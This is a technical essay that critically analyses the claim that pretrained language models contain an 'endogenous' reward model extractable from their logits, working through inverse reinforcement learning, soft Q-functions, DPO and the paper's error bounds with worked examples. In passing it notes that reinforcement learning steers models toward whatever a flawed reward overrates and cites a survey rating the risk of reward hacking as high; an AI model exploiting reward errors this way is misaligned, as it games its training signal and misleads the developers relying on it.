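# Do pretrained language models already contain a general reward model?

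## What is claimed, and the ideas it rests on

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better responses. Developers of large language models use these numbers to rank candidate answers and to train the language model. During training, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write answers that score well. A good reward model is expensive because the usual method is to have people compare pairs of responses, then train a separate neural network to predict their choices.

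In June 2025, Yi-Chen Li, Xu and colleagues at Nanjing University argued in *Generalist Reward Models* that the separate network is unnecessary. They claim that every language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model that a short formula can extract. They call it the endogenous reward.

### The claim

The claim covers any model trained by standard next-token prediction, whether on general text alone or also with supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token training on example answers. Li and colleagues call both kinds "base models". Most researchers in the field reserve the term for models trained only on general text, and the difference matters for understanding what the experiments tested.

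The formula extracts a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a response. It calculates these scores from the model's logits, the raw scores the model already computes for every possible next token. Adding up the token scores gives a score for the whole response. The method requires no preference data or further training.

Li and colleagues argue that the endogenous reward is equivalent to the reward that offline inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the model's training text. This method infers rewards from recorded behaviour. They also argue that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward produces a model with a better theoretical bound on its errors than the original. They say the improvement comes only once, because the improved model is already optimal for any reward that could be extracted from it.

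The word "generalist" in Li and colleagues' title refers to scoring tasks beyond those a program can check. A program can compare a sum with the right answer, but most tasks have no such check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, name accurate rewards beyond such verifiable questions as a key challenge for reinforcement learning on language models. Li and colleagues think the endogenous reward meets this challenge because the same model can score by a different standard when the instruction in its prompt changes.

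In the standard pipeline, developers fine-tune a model on examples, train a reward model on human preferences, and then run reinforcement learning against that reward model. Li and colleagues say the second stage is obsolete and call the result "a paradigm-shifting simplification". They think preference data would still be useful, because developers could add it to pre-training or fine-tuning to improve the model's own scores. They also expect the method to work for image, video and music models that generate their output token by token.

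### Text as a sequence of decisions

The case for looking for a reward inside a language model starts with its logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. Suppose the text so far is "The color of the sky is" and only three tokens can follow. The model gives "blue" a logit of 4, "grey" a logit of 2 and "loud" a logit of −1. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three, which gives about 88% for "blue", 12% for "grey" and under 1% for "loud". Next-token training adjusts the logits so that the tokens that come next in the training text get high probability.

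The log-likelihood of a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole response, and it equals the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The log-probability of "blue" here is about −0.13.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, so both sets of logits fit the training text equally well. This doesn't matter when logits are used only to compute probabilities, but it becomes a problem when someone wants to interpret the logits as meaningful quantities in themselves.

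Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, use the same sentence about the sky to describe writing as a decision process. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Choosing "is" in the state "The color of the sky" always leads to the state "The color of the sky is", because the transition only appends the token. A robot's actions have less certain results, since its wheels may slip. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, but nothing in the text process gives "blue" a higher reward than "grey", so the reward has to come from data.

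In this vocabulary, next-token prediction is behaviour cloning, which means copying what the expert did in each state. Its well-known weakness, which Sun and van der Schaar also describe, is that errors compound. One wrong token puts the model in a state unlike those in its training text, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the response's length, so a response ten times as long may contain a hundred times as many mistakes. Li and colleagues derive a better guarantee, in which the worst case grows only in proportion to length.

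### Reward models and the penalty for drifting

The conventional way to supply the missing reward starts from human comparisons. As the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, developers have a language model write several responses to one input, gather people's judgments of them, and then train a network, usually built on a pre-trained language model, to give each prompt and response a single score. The training maximises the probability of the preferences that people expressed, and the standard formula for that probability is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

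P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the formula predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because this formula too depends only on the difference between the scores.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to get high scores, and without a constraint the model learns to exploit errors in them. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) cites simulations in which optimising a learned reward too much lowered the true one. The usual safeguard is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single response, the penalty is a coefficient β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the model in training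 to its probability under a fixed reference model, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If β is 0.1, a response that training has made ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points. The survey adds that the penalty is not sufficient by itself.

### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning uses a reward to learn behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations.

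Inferring a reward from demonstrations is hard because many different rewards can explain the same behavior. A driver who always takes the ring road may care about speed or may dislike traffic lights. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a reward of zero for everything explains the driver's choice, because it makes every route equally good and so any choice is optimal.

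They solved this by requiring the reward to do more than make the observed routes optimal. Among all the probability distributions over routes that match the observed driving on average, for example in miles of motorway and number of left turns, they choose the one with maximum entropy, because it adds no further assumptions. Under that distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Two routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely. An all-zero reward would make every route equally likely, so it no longer fits a driver who plainly favours some roads.

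Ziebart and colleagues fitted this model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared about 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a baseline that predicted the fastest route. They inferred the reward from the drivers' demonstrations, without any ratings.

This treatment reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it. Sun and van der Schaar make the general point that reward models from inverse reinforcement learning are not unique, and that different assumptions lead to different models.

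### Soft Q and soft value

Li and colleagues' argument rests on a single-step version of the exponential rule for whole routes. An ordinary optimal agent takes the best action every time, whereas a language model spreads its probability over many tokens. An agent is optimal in the entropy-regularised, or "soft", sense if it maximises its total reward plus a bonus at each step for keeping its choices spread out. The bonus equals a temperature α times the entropy of those choices.

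Its soft Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected future reward, bonus included, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The agent's best policy is to choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α). The soft value of a state sums up what the state is worth before the choice:

V(s) = α · log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α), with the sum running over all actions a

Suppose that α is 1 and the sky sentence ends with the next token. The reward is 4 for "blue", 2 for "grey" and −1 for "loud". Nothing comes afterwards, so these rewards are the Q-values. The agent then picks "blue" 88% of the time and "grey" 12%. The soft value of the state is about 4.13, slightly above the highest reward, because occasionally choosing "grey" adds an entropy bonus.

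A language model with logits of 4, 2 and −1 chooses among tokens with the same probabilities as a soft-optimal agent choosing among actions with Q-values of 4, 2 and −1. Li and colleagues treat the logits as a soft Q-function. To recover a token's reward, they take its logit and subtract the soft value of the state that the token leads to.

The resemblance may prove little, because any set of non-zero probabilities is the softmax of some set of numbers, whether or not anybody was maximising a reward when the text was produced. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same soft-optimal equations to explain why language models might contain neurons that predict value, but explicitly offers them as motivation, not as a rigorous proof. Li and colleagues claim a proof, so their argument depends heavily on its assumptions.

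### What earlier methods needed

The work on language models came about seventeen years after the work on taxi routes, and the last method differs from the earlier ones in the kind of data it requires.

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for imitating an expert. Many imitation methods train a reward and a policy against each other, which is often unstable. A lemma in *IQ-Learn* shows that, for a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one soft Q-function, and vice versa. The inverse soft Bellman operator converts a Q-function to its reward, so a learner can fit the Q-function alone and then compute the reward from it. The method needs expert demonstrations and a training run to fit the Q-function to them. Li and colleagues directly borrow its change of variables from rewards to Q-functions.

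In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy and the reward determine each other, up to a constant for each prompt, so DPO can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with an expression in terms of the policy. The trained model carries an implicit reward equal to β times the difference between its log-likelihood for a response and the reference model's. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues used soft Q-learning to extend this interpretation to single tokens in "From r to Q*". Both papers dispense with a separate reward model but still need human or AI comparisons.

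Other work from 2024 applied inverse reinforcement learning to fine-tuning. Sun and van der Schaar showed that supervised fine-tuning minimises one kind of divergence between the demonstrations and the model's output, and that minimising the reverse divergence leads to a reward model. They train a second network to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own responses, and use its output as the reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues also learned from demonstrations, in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Chenliang Li, Jiaxiang Li and others combined demonstrations with preferences. These methods all start from good human responses for the task and involve training beyond ordinary next-token prediction.

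The mathematics in Li and colleagues' June 2025 paper is mostly that of *IQ-Learn*. The paper adds the observation that, for text, pre-training a language model has already done the fitting, and the logits are the result. The endogenous reward needs no preference data, new demonstrations or further training. It still depends on demonstrations, because the training corpus serves as the expert demonstrations. A crawl of the web is less obviously a reliable expert than the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who knew their way around the city.

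### How the field has received it

In a paragraph of their survey, Pan and colleagues report the claim as proved and call the approach theoretically grounded, but they list two conditions: the training data must be near-optimal expert demonstrations, and text generation must be a token-level decision process with deterministic transitions. The second condition holds by construction, but the first is a substantive assumption about the data.

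Some later work builds on the idea with fewer reservations. *LC-ERD* (2026), which is about rewards for training models to reason, treats the logits as a proxy for the reward structure of natural language and describes the recovered reward as unique. That is hard to reconcile with the example of the added 10, because adding a different constant to the logits in each state changes the recovered token rewards without changing any probability.

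The survey by Pan and colleagues also lists nearly the same quantity under two headings, which leads to the main dispute. It places the endogenous reward under rewards from models, next to DPO's implicit reward, and notes that the endogenous reward can take a form equivalent to the log-probability of a token. It places rewarding a model with the log-likelihood of its own response under self-reward, where it warns of spurious gains and rates the risk of reward hacking as high.

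One objection to the endogenous reward is therefore that it may mostly reflect the probability the model assigns to a text, in which case calling it a judgment of quality would be an overstatement. Another is that it inherits the model's biases. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward could amplify outputs that fit the model's learned patterns but are false or harmful.

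## How a reward is computed from a model's logits

To score a response, a program runs the language model once over the prompt and response, without generating any text. This produces a full set of logits at every position. Each token's reward is its logit minus the soft value of the next state, which the program calculates from the logits at the next position.

Li and colleagues derive this recipe from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra and shows which parts of the reward the training text determines.

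### From a search over rewards to maximum likelihood

The "expert" here is whoever wrote the training text. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning compares the expert with a rival policy π and searches for the reward r that makes the expert look best:

max over r, min over π: E_expert[Σ r(s,a)] − E_π[Σ (r(s,a) + α · entropy of π in state s)]

Each E is an average over texts, written either by the expert or by π, and each Σ is a sum over the tokens of a text. The minimisation selects the policy with the highest total of reward and entropy bonus. The maximisation then selects the reward under which the expert trails that policy by the least. Adding one point to every response's reward doesn't help, since it raises the scores of the expert and the policy equally.

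The strongest rival is the soft-optimal agent, whose total, bonus included, equals the soft value of the prompt, V(s₁). Substituting this removes the minimisation:

max over r: average over training texts of [Σ r(s,a) − V(s₁)]

This is still infeasible to compute directly, because V(s₁) depends on the rewards of every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible responses of ten tokens.

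The change of variable borrowed from *IQ-Learn* avoids the problem. Since rewards and soft Q-functions correspond one to one, the search can run over Q-functions instead. For text, the soft Q-function satisfies Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), where s' is the text with the token added. Rearranging gives the inverse soft Bellman operator:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s')

For a response of two tokens, the quantity in square brackets becomes:

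Q(s₁,a₁) − V(s₂) + Q(s₂,a₂) − V(s₃) − V(s₁)

Here s₃ is the finished response, which has no future and so a value of 0. The remaining terms regroup into pairs that each concern a single state:

[Q(s₁,a₁) − V(s₁)] + [Q(s₂,a₂) − V(s₂)]

The terms for longer responses regroup in the same way, which is called telescoping. Each pair equals α log π(a|s), where π is the policy given by the softmax of Q/α. The objective is therefore α times the log-likelihood of the training text, which next-token training maximises.

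This is Li and colleagues' Proposition 1: if a model's logits maximise the likelihood of the training text, they also solve the inverse reinforcement learning problem. The proof is brief because the two problems have the same objective. Ordinary language models apply the softmax to the logits directly, which corresponds to α = 1. (Some formulas in the preprint appear to divide by α outside the exponential. The derivation needs exp(Q/α), and the preprint's own definition of V has it.)

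The proposition calls the logits "a solution", and the indefinite article is important, because there are infinitely many others.

### The reward for a token and for a response

Since Q(s,a) equals α log π(a|s) + V(s), the token reward has a second form:

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s')

A token's reward is its log-probability, times α, plus the drop in soft value that comes with choosing it. Over a whole response, the soft value of each intermediate state enters once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so only the first survives:

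reward of response = α log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

Two responses to the same prompt have the same V(prompt), so the sequence reward ranks them exactly as their log-likelihoods do. Li and colleagues derive this result and write that a response that appears often in the training data gets a higher likelihood, and so a higher reward.

The identity depends on how a program treats the end of the response. Li and colleagues set Q to 0 for every token after the end, which makes the final soft value α times the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 11.5 for 100,000 tokens at α = 1. Subtracting this constant from every response's reward does not change the ranking. A program that instead used the model's logits after the last token would subtract a different amount from each response's reward, which could change the ranking.

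### A model with two tokens

Suppose a model knows only the tokens A and B and always writes two of them. Let α be 1 and the value of a finished response be 0. The logits and the soft values that follow from them are:

| Text so far | Logit of A | Logit of B | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2 | 1 | 2.313 |
| Prompt, A | 0 | 1 | 1.313 |
| Prompt, B | 3 | 0 | 3.049 |

In the response AB, the first token has a logit of 2 and leads to a state worth 1.313, so its reward is 0.687. The second token has a logit of 1 and ends the response, so its reward is 1. The total is 1.687.

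In the response BA, the first token has a logit of 1 and leads to a state with a value of 3.049. The formula treats the logit as the sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next state, so the first token's reward is 1 − 3.049 = −2.049. The second token's reward is 3, so the total is 0.951.

The model generates AB with probability 53% and BA with probability 26%. Their log-likelihoods are −0.627 and −1.362. Adding the prompt's soft value of 2.313 to each reproduces the two totals, apart from rounding.

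Now add 5 to both logits in the middle row, so that after a first A the logits are 5 and 6. The model writes every response with the same probability as before. The soft value of that state rises by 5, to 6.313, and the token rewards change:

| Logits | First A | Then B | Total for AB | First B | Then A | Total for BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.687 | 1 | 1.687 | −2.049 | 3 | 0.951 |
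| 5 added after A | −4.313 | 6 | 1.687 | −2.049 | 3 | 0.951 |

The totals stay the same, but on the first token, A is better by 2.7 points with the original logits and B is better by 2.3 points with the altered ones.

### What the training text leaves open

The two sets of logits give the same probabilities, so the next-token prediction objective does not favor either one. A model has one free constant for each state, meaning each possible text so far, and changing the constant moves reward between the token that leads into that state and the token that leads out of it.

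This is an instance of reward shaping, which redistributes reward along a path without changing which path is best. Li and colleagues describe the endogenous reward as a shaped version of the token's log-probability. They also accept that nobody could recover the expert's true reward even with full knowledge of the expert's policy, so they restrict their theorem about the reward's accuracy to comparisons between two responses to the same prompt.

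Comparing rewards across prompts is also unreliable. Adding 5 to both logits in the table's top row would raise the reward of every response to that prompt by 5. So if an answer about tax has a higher reward than an answer about cooking, we can't conclude that it is the better answer.

One natural way to remove the freedom in choosing the logits is to replace them with the log-probabilities. These are also valid logits, since the softmax turns them back into the same probabilities. They make the soft value of every state 0, so the endogenous reward of a token is its log-probability. This choice is a convention, since the alternatives are equally consistent with the training text and the inverse reinforcement learning objective.

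*LC-ERD* tries to prove in an appendix that the recovered reward is unique. It starts from the correct premise that two rewards can produce the same optimal policy if they differ by a potential, a number attached to each state. It then argues that the softmax "anchors" the potential because it must normalise the probabilities at every step, and that the recovered reward is therefore the unique one with the smallest norm.

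The two-token model is a counterexample. The softmax turns both versions of its logits into properly normalised probabilities, yet the first A earns a reward of 0.687 in one version and −4.313 in the other. Normalising discards the constant added to the logits, so it can't determine the constant's value. The argument is right that a given set of logits determines its soft values, and hence its rewards, but different sets of logits can fit the same data.

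The claim about the smallest norm is also false. In the original model, the squares of the six token rewards (including those for AA and BB) sum to about 14.7. Subtracting 1.5 from both logits after a first B changes no probability but lowers the sum to about 6.3. Finding the reward with the smallest norm would take a separate search, which the inverse soft Bellman operator doesn't perform.

The appendix also gives a formula that shows why the loss does not determine the constant. The gradient for each logit is proportional to the model's probability for that token minus the token's frequency in the data. These differences add up to zero across the vocabulary, so the loss never pushes all the logits in a state up or down together. The constant can still drift in a real network, because the same parameters produce the logits for every state, but its value does not affect the loss.

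Researchers can give the constant a meaning by training it, but this requires an objective beyond ordinary next-token prediction. E-ARM, the method in *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022), uses the softmax's extra degree of freedom to define an energy function, which scores how well a piece of text fits, and trains the model with it.

### Why the weights in EndoRM matter

The free constants would be a technicality if everyone used only the plain sum of the token rewards. Li and colleagues' implementation, EndoRM, uses a weighted sum:

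reward of response = Σ max(γ^(h−1), β) · r(s_h, a_h), with h counting the tokens from 1

They justify the weights by pointing out that earlier tokens influence later ones. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs, they set γ to 0.93 and β to 0.03, so every token from the fiftieth onward has 3% of the first token's weight. On a second benchmark, Multifaceted-Bench, and in their reinforcement learning experiment, they set γ to 0.95 and β to 0, so the hundredth token has about 0.6% of the first token's weight.

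With unequal weights, the soft values no longer cancel. In the two-token model with γ = 0.95 and β = 0, AB scores 0.687 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.637 and BA scores 0.801. Adding 5 to the logits after a first A lowers AB's score to 1.387. Adding 20 instead lowers it to 0.637, below BA's score, although the model still writes AB twice as often as BA.

EndoRM's score is therefore a weighted log-likelihood, plus the prompt's soft value, minus a weighted sum of the soft values at later positions. That last term could carry useful information, but it also contains whatever constants training left in the logits, and the derivation gives no reason to expect those constants to track quality. Li and colleagues' proofs concern the unweighted sum, so I would read the benchmark scores as a test of the weighted formula and not of the theory behind it.

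*LC-ERD* has a similar problem for a different reason. Its token reward subtracts γV(s'), with γ set to 0.95 in the experiments, but the proof it gives for treating logits as a Q-function uses an undiscounted objective. With γ below 1, the soft values don't cancel even in an undiscounted sum of the token rewards.

### The same result for fine-tuning

In October 2025 a group at Monash University published a closely related proof for supervised fine-tuning. Jiangnan Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, start from the objective that *IQ-Learn* maximises once it has solved for the policy:

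E_expert[Σ (Q(s,a) − V(s'))] − E[V(s₁)]

Adding and subtracting V(s) at each token and regrouping the terms turns the *IQ-Learn* objective into the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore equivalent to *IQ-Learn*, provided that future rewards are not discounted and the objective has no additional penalty on the reward. A discount would stop the sum from collapsing into an ordinary likelihood.

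The second condition removes the convex penalty that methods of this family usually place on rewards. Jiangnan Li and colleagues explain that the penalty is meant to make the reward identifiable and the estimate stable. Without it, *IQ-Learn* reduces to likelihood training but has no way to choose among the rewards that fit the data. Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the reward in terms of the error in the policy. That bound assumes a strongly convex penalty, and the equivalence with likelihood training has none, so the bound does not cover the reward read from a fine-tuned model's logits.

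The algebra is the same as in the Nanjing proof, and it works for any text, whether skilled annotators or forum users wrote it. The Nanjing group keeps the soft values in the token reward, whereas the Monash group drops them and uses log-probabilities, from which it subtracts those of an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

In theory, dropping the soft values should not affect reinforcement learning. From any point in a response, the remaining log-probabilities add up to the remaining rewards minus V(s), the soft value at that point. V(s) does not depend on the tokens that follow, so subtracting it does not change the average direction of the training update, though it can make individual updates noisier.

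The experiments suggest that the noise matters. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses to AlpacaEval instructions with those of the fine-tuned model that training started from. Llama-3.1-8B won 60.6% of comparisons when trained with the full method, and Mistral-7B won 61.0%. With a variant that kept the soft values, they won 58.8% and 53.9%. The formula that Jiangnan Li and colleagues give for this variant also omits the earlier checkpoint, so the soft values may not explain the whole gap. They also varied the discount from 0.93 to 1 and got the best results with no discount, but they tested this on their own reward, not EndoRM's.

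### Language models as energy-based models

Blondel, Sander and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached the same formulas without assuming an expert. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (2025), they prove that autoregressive models correspond exactly to energy-based models. An autoregressive model, like nearly all large language models, gives probabilities for one token at a time. An energy-based model scores each complete response and makes the response's probability proportional to the exponential of that score, as Ziebart and colleagues did for taxi routes.

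Their conversion from logits to token scores is r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s'), except for the token that ends the response, whose score is its logit. With this exception, the conversion requires no assumption about padding after the last token. The conversion is a bijection, so every table of token scores corresponds to exactly one table of logits. The energy-based model built from the scores gives each response the same probability as the autoregressive model built from the logits.

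The two-token model also illustrates the proof's account of the prompt's soft value, V(prompt). The four possible responses, AB, BA, AA and BB, have rewards of 1.687, 0.951, 0.687 and −2.049. The exponentials of these rewards add up to about 10.1, and the logarithm of that sum is V(prompt), 2.313. Subtracting this constant from a response's reward gives the logarithm of the response's probability.

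The bijection relates tables of token scores to tables of logits. Many tables of logits produce the same probabilities, and each has its own table of token scores. The bijection is therefore consistent with the free constants and does not support the uniqueness claim in *LC-ERD*.

Blondel and colleagues calculate that converting logits to scores takes time proportional to the response's length, while converting scores to logits takes time that grows exponentially with it. Next-token training avoids the slower conversion because it fits the logits to text directly. In experiments with models small enough for exact calculation, they trained one model to produce logits and another to produce scores on the same synthetic data, and both converged to the same minimum loss. The equivalence assumes that the models can represent any function. A real language model has to estimate the soft value of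 all possible continuations from the text so far, and it may do this badly.

Blondel and colleagues mainly conclude that next-token prediction can in principle produce models that plan ahead, since the logits must account for future tokens. But the proof rests on the chain rule of probability, which holds for every distribution over texts, so even a model trained on random strings of letters would have an endogenous reward.

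### Verifiers that answer "Yes"

Li and colleagues claim that their formula covers generative verifiers, an existing family of reward models, as special cases. A generative verifier is a language model that takes a question and a proposed answer, followed by a prompt such as "Is the answer correct?". Its score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". To fit this into their framework, they treat the question, answer and prompt together as the starting state, and "Yes" as a one-token response. They write that the reward is then α log π(Yes | question, answer, prompt), which ranks answers in the same order as the verifier's probability. They make a similar argument for verifiers that compare two answers, and conclude that Proposition 1 gives all these methods a theoretical justification.

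This reduction omits the soft value of the starting state. Their own identity sets the reward of a response equal to its log-likelihood plus that soft value. Two responses to the same prompt have the same soft value, so it cancels when their rewards are compared. But the verifier's starting state includes the answer being evaluated, so each answer has its own soft value, and the two need not cancel.

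Suppose the verifier outputs "Yes" or "No" for each answer. For the first answer, the logits are 2 and 0, which gives "Yes" a probability of 88%. For the second, they are 3 and 3, which gives 50%, so the verifier ranks the first answer higher. The endogenous reward of a single final token is its logit, so the formula gives the first answer a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 3, which reverses the ranking. The two methods agree in general only if one first replaces the logits with log-probabilities, which sets every soft value to 0.

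Even with that repair, the verifier and EndoRM measure different things in the same model. EndoRM adds up scores for the tokens of the answer, while the verifier prompts the model to assess the answer and scores only the reply. A model may well assign a high probability to a wrong answer, because people often make that mistake, and still reply "No" when asked whether it is correct. In their experiments, Li and colleagues treat the generative verifier as a competitor to EndoRM, and the two get different scores.

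## What the proofs establish and what they assume

A reward that solves the inverse reinforcement learning problem could still be inaccurate, and training on it might not help. Li and colleagues address both concerns with theorems that compare the language model with an idealised "expert" whose text the model learned to predict.

The theorems use two quantities, H and ε. H is the number of tokens in a response, which Li and colleagues assume is the same for every response. ε measures how badly the model imitates the expert. It is the largest difference between the log-probabilities that the expert and the model give to any possible next token after any possible text. If ε is 0.01, every next-token probability in the model is within about 1% of the expert's.

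### The two theorems

Theorem 1 concerns choices between two responses to the same prompt. If the probability of a choice is computed with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the endogenous reward instead of the expert's true reward changes that probability by at most αHε/2.

The proof assumes that the expert is soft-optimal for the true reward. The true reward of a response then has the same form as the endogenous reward, with the expert's log-likelihood in place of the model's. The constants for the prompt cancel when two responses to it are compared. Each of the H tokens adds an error of at most ε to the log-likelihood, so each response's reward is off by at most αHε, and the difference between two responses' rewards by at most 2αHε. The slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is at most 1/4, so the preference probability is off by at most αHε/2.

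Theorem 2 bounds how far a model's value falls short of the expert's. A model's value is the average total reward of its responses, where each token earns a true reward between 0 and 1. The shortfall is at most of order H²ε for the base model and of order Hε after reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. With the constants from the proofs, the bounds are (√2/2)·H(H+1)ε and 2αHε. For H = 500 tokens, ε = 0.001 and α = 1, the shortfall is at most 177 points for the base model and 1 point for the trained model, out of a possible 500.

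The first bound is the standard one for behaviour cloning, where up to h errors have accumulated by the hth token. Adding 1 + 2 + … + H gives H(H+1)/2. The printed proof mistakenly omits a square root when it converts a KL divergence into a distance between distributions. With the root restored, the argument would give H²√ε. The theorem still holds, because a limit of ε on every log-probability error directly limits that distance to about ε.

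The proof of the second bound instead starts from the fact that, on any single response, the true reward and a shaped version of the endogenous reward differ by at most αHε. The trained model is optimal for the endogenous reward, so it scores at least as high on that reward as the expert. Replacing the true reward with the endogenous one adds an error of at most αHε for the expert's responses and the same for the trained model's, so the trained model's true reward is at most 2αHε below the expert's.

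### The worst token in the worst text

Both theorems are useful only when ε is small, and next-token training does not make ε small. Training reduces the average error on text like the training text, while ε is the maximum error over every token after every possible text, including gibberish nobody has written.

Suppose that in some state the expert gives an absurd token a probability of one in a billion and the model gives it one in a million. This mistake adds only about a millionth to the model's average loss in that state, so training would do almost nothing to correct it. But the log-probabilities differ by log 1,000, or 6.9, so ε is at least 6.9. For a response of 500 tokens with α = 1, the bound in Theorem 1 on the difference between two probabilities is then at least 1,727, which is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To guarantee an error below 0.1 at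 that length, ε would have to be under 0.0004. If the expert gives any token zero probability, ε is infinite.

The second theorem needs something like a bound on the maximum error because its proof adds two errors. The first is an average over the expert's text, which next-token training controls. The second is an average over the text that the trained model writes. Reinforcement learning steers that model towards whatever the endogenous reward overrates, so the average error on the training text puts no useful limit on the second error. This is the usual problem of a learner exploiting a flawed reward, and the theorem avoids it by assuming that the reward has no large errors anywhere.

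### A reward that equals the authors' habits

Li and colleagues also assume that the expert is soft-optimal for a single unknown true reward. Mathematically, any expert satisfies this assumption, because the expert's log-likelihood multiplied by α is always such a reward.

The "true reward" in the theorems measures how common a response is among the people who wrote the training text. The more common of two answers to a question therefore has the higher true reward, even if it is wrong. That may be reasonable when the text consists of worked solutions by good mathematicians, but the theorems give no reason to think that the more common responses in a crawl of the web are more helpful or more truthful.

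### Where the quadratic term comes from

Li and colleagues present the change from H² to H as the theoretical case for reinforcement learning, on the grounds that it removes the compounding errors of imitation. The H² depends partly on how reward is scaled. Each token can earn a point, so a response of H tokens can earn H points. If the whole response instead earns between 0 and 1, as when a program marks a maths answer, the base model's bound is also linear in H. The model's probability for any complete response is within a factor of e^(Hε) of the expert's, so when Hε is small their average rewards differ by at most about Hε/2.

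Dividing all rewards by H removes the quadratic term from one model's bound, but it also shrinks the other model's bound by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. The expert behaves as before only if α is also divided by H, which turns 2αHε into 2αε in terms of the old α.

The ratio is also exaggerated because the proof adds up token errors as though they all pushed in the same direction. If every log-probability is within ε of the expert's, the KL divergence between model and expert at a single token is at most ε²/2. These divergences add up to at most Hε²/2 over a response of H tokens. Pinsker's inequality, which converts a divergence into a limit on differences in average reward, then caps the base model's shortfall at H^1.5·ε/2 with token rewards. In the example with 500 tokens and an ε of 0.001, that is 5.6 points instead of 177, so the quadratic bound is true but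 loose, even under the paper's own assumptions.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, also analyse whole sequences instead of adding up single steps, and they work with the average error that training controls. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, they prove that imitation with the logarithmic loss (the loss used in next-token training) has a shortfall of at most

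8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The bound depends on length only through R and |Π|. For a fixed class of policies, it does not grow with length if the whole answer receives a single reward between 0 and 1, but it grows linearly if each token is rewarded. The class must contain the expert, and it must share parameters across positions, as the networks behind language models do.

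People who write text do not always choose the same next word. For experts who vary their choices, Foster and colleagues prove that with token rewards, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the text's length. No imitation algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, even one that can ask the expert questions. Theorem 2 does not contradict this result, because its bounds are in terms of ε and it does not establish how much text is needed to make ε small. Its reward also depends on the expert's probabilities, whereas Foster and colleagues allow any reward.

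Foster and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory where its conditions hold. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did grow in the task closest to language, where a transformer had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert, which needs a more complex network for longer strings. Compounding error can therefore be a problem for language models, but training on next-token prediction doesn't automatically cause it.

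### What the optimal policy writes

Even if both upper bounds are correct, they do not show that reinforcement learning improves the model, because the trained model can have a smaller bound but a larger actual shortfall from the expert. Suppose responses are one token long, and the expert chooses A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49, while the base model chooses A with probability 0.49 and B with probability 0.51. With α = 1, A's true reward exceeds B's by 0.04, and the base model's average reward is 0.0008 below the expert's. Reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward makes the model always choose B, which raises the shortfall to 0.0204, about 25 times as much, even though both bounds in Theorem 2 still hold.

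The trained model always chooses B because the theorem defines it as the policy that maximizes endogenous reward, with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. For any given prompt, more likely responses have higher rewards, so this policy always writes the most likely response.

The expert, by contrast, is optimal only with an entropy bonus, but Theorem 2 evaluates every policy without one. This mismatch can produce a gain that doesn't come from correcting errors. Suppose the two-token model from the previous section imitates its expert perfectly, so ε is 0. Both then get an average reward of 1.25, while the trained model always writes AB and gets 1.69. Since there were no compounding errors to remove, the gain comes from assuming that the most likely response is the best one and always writing it.

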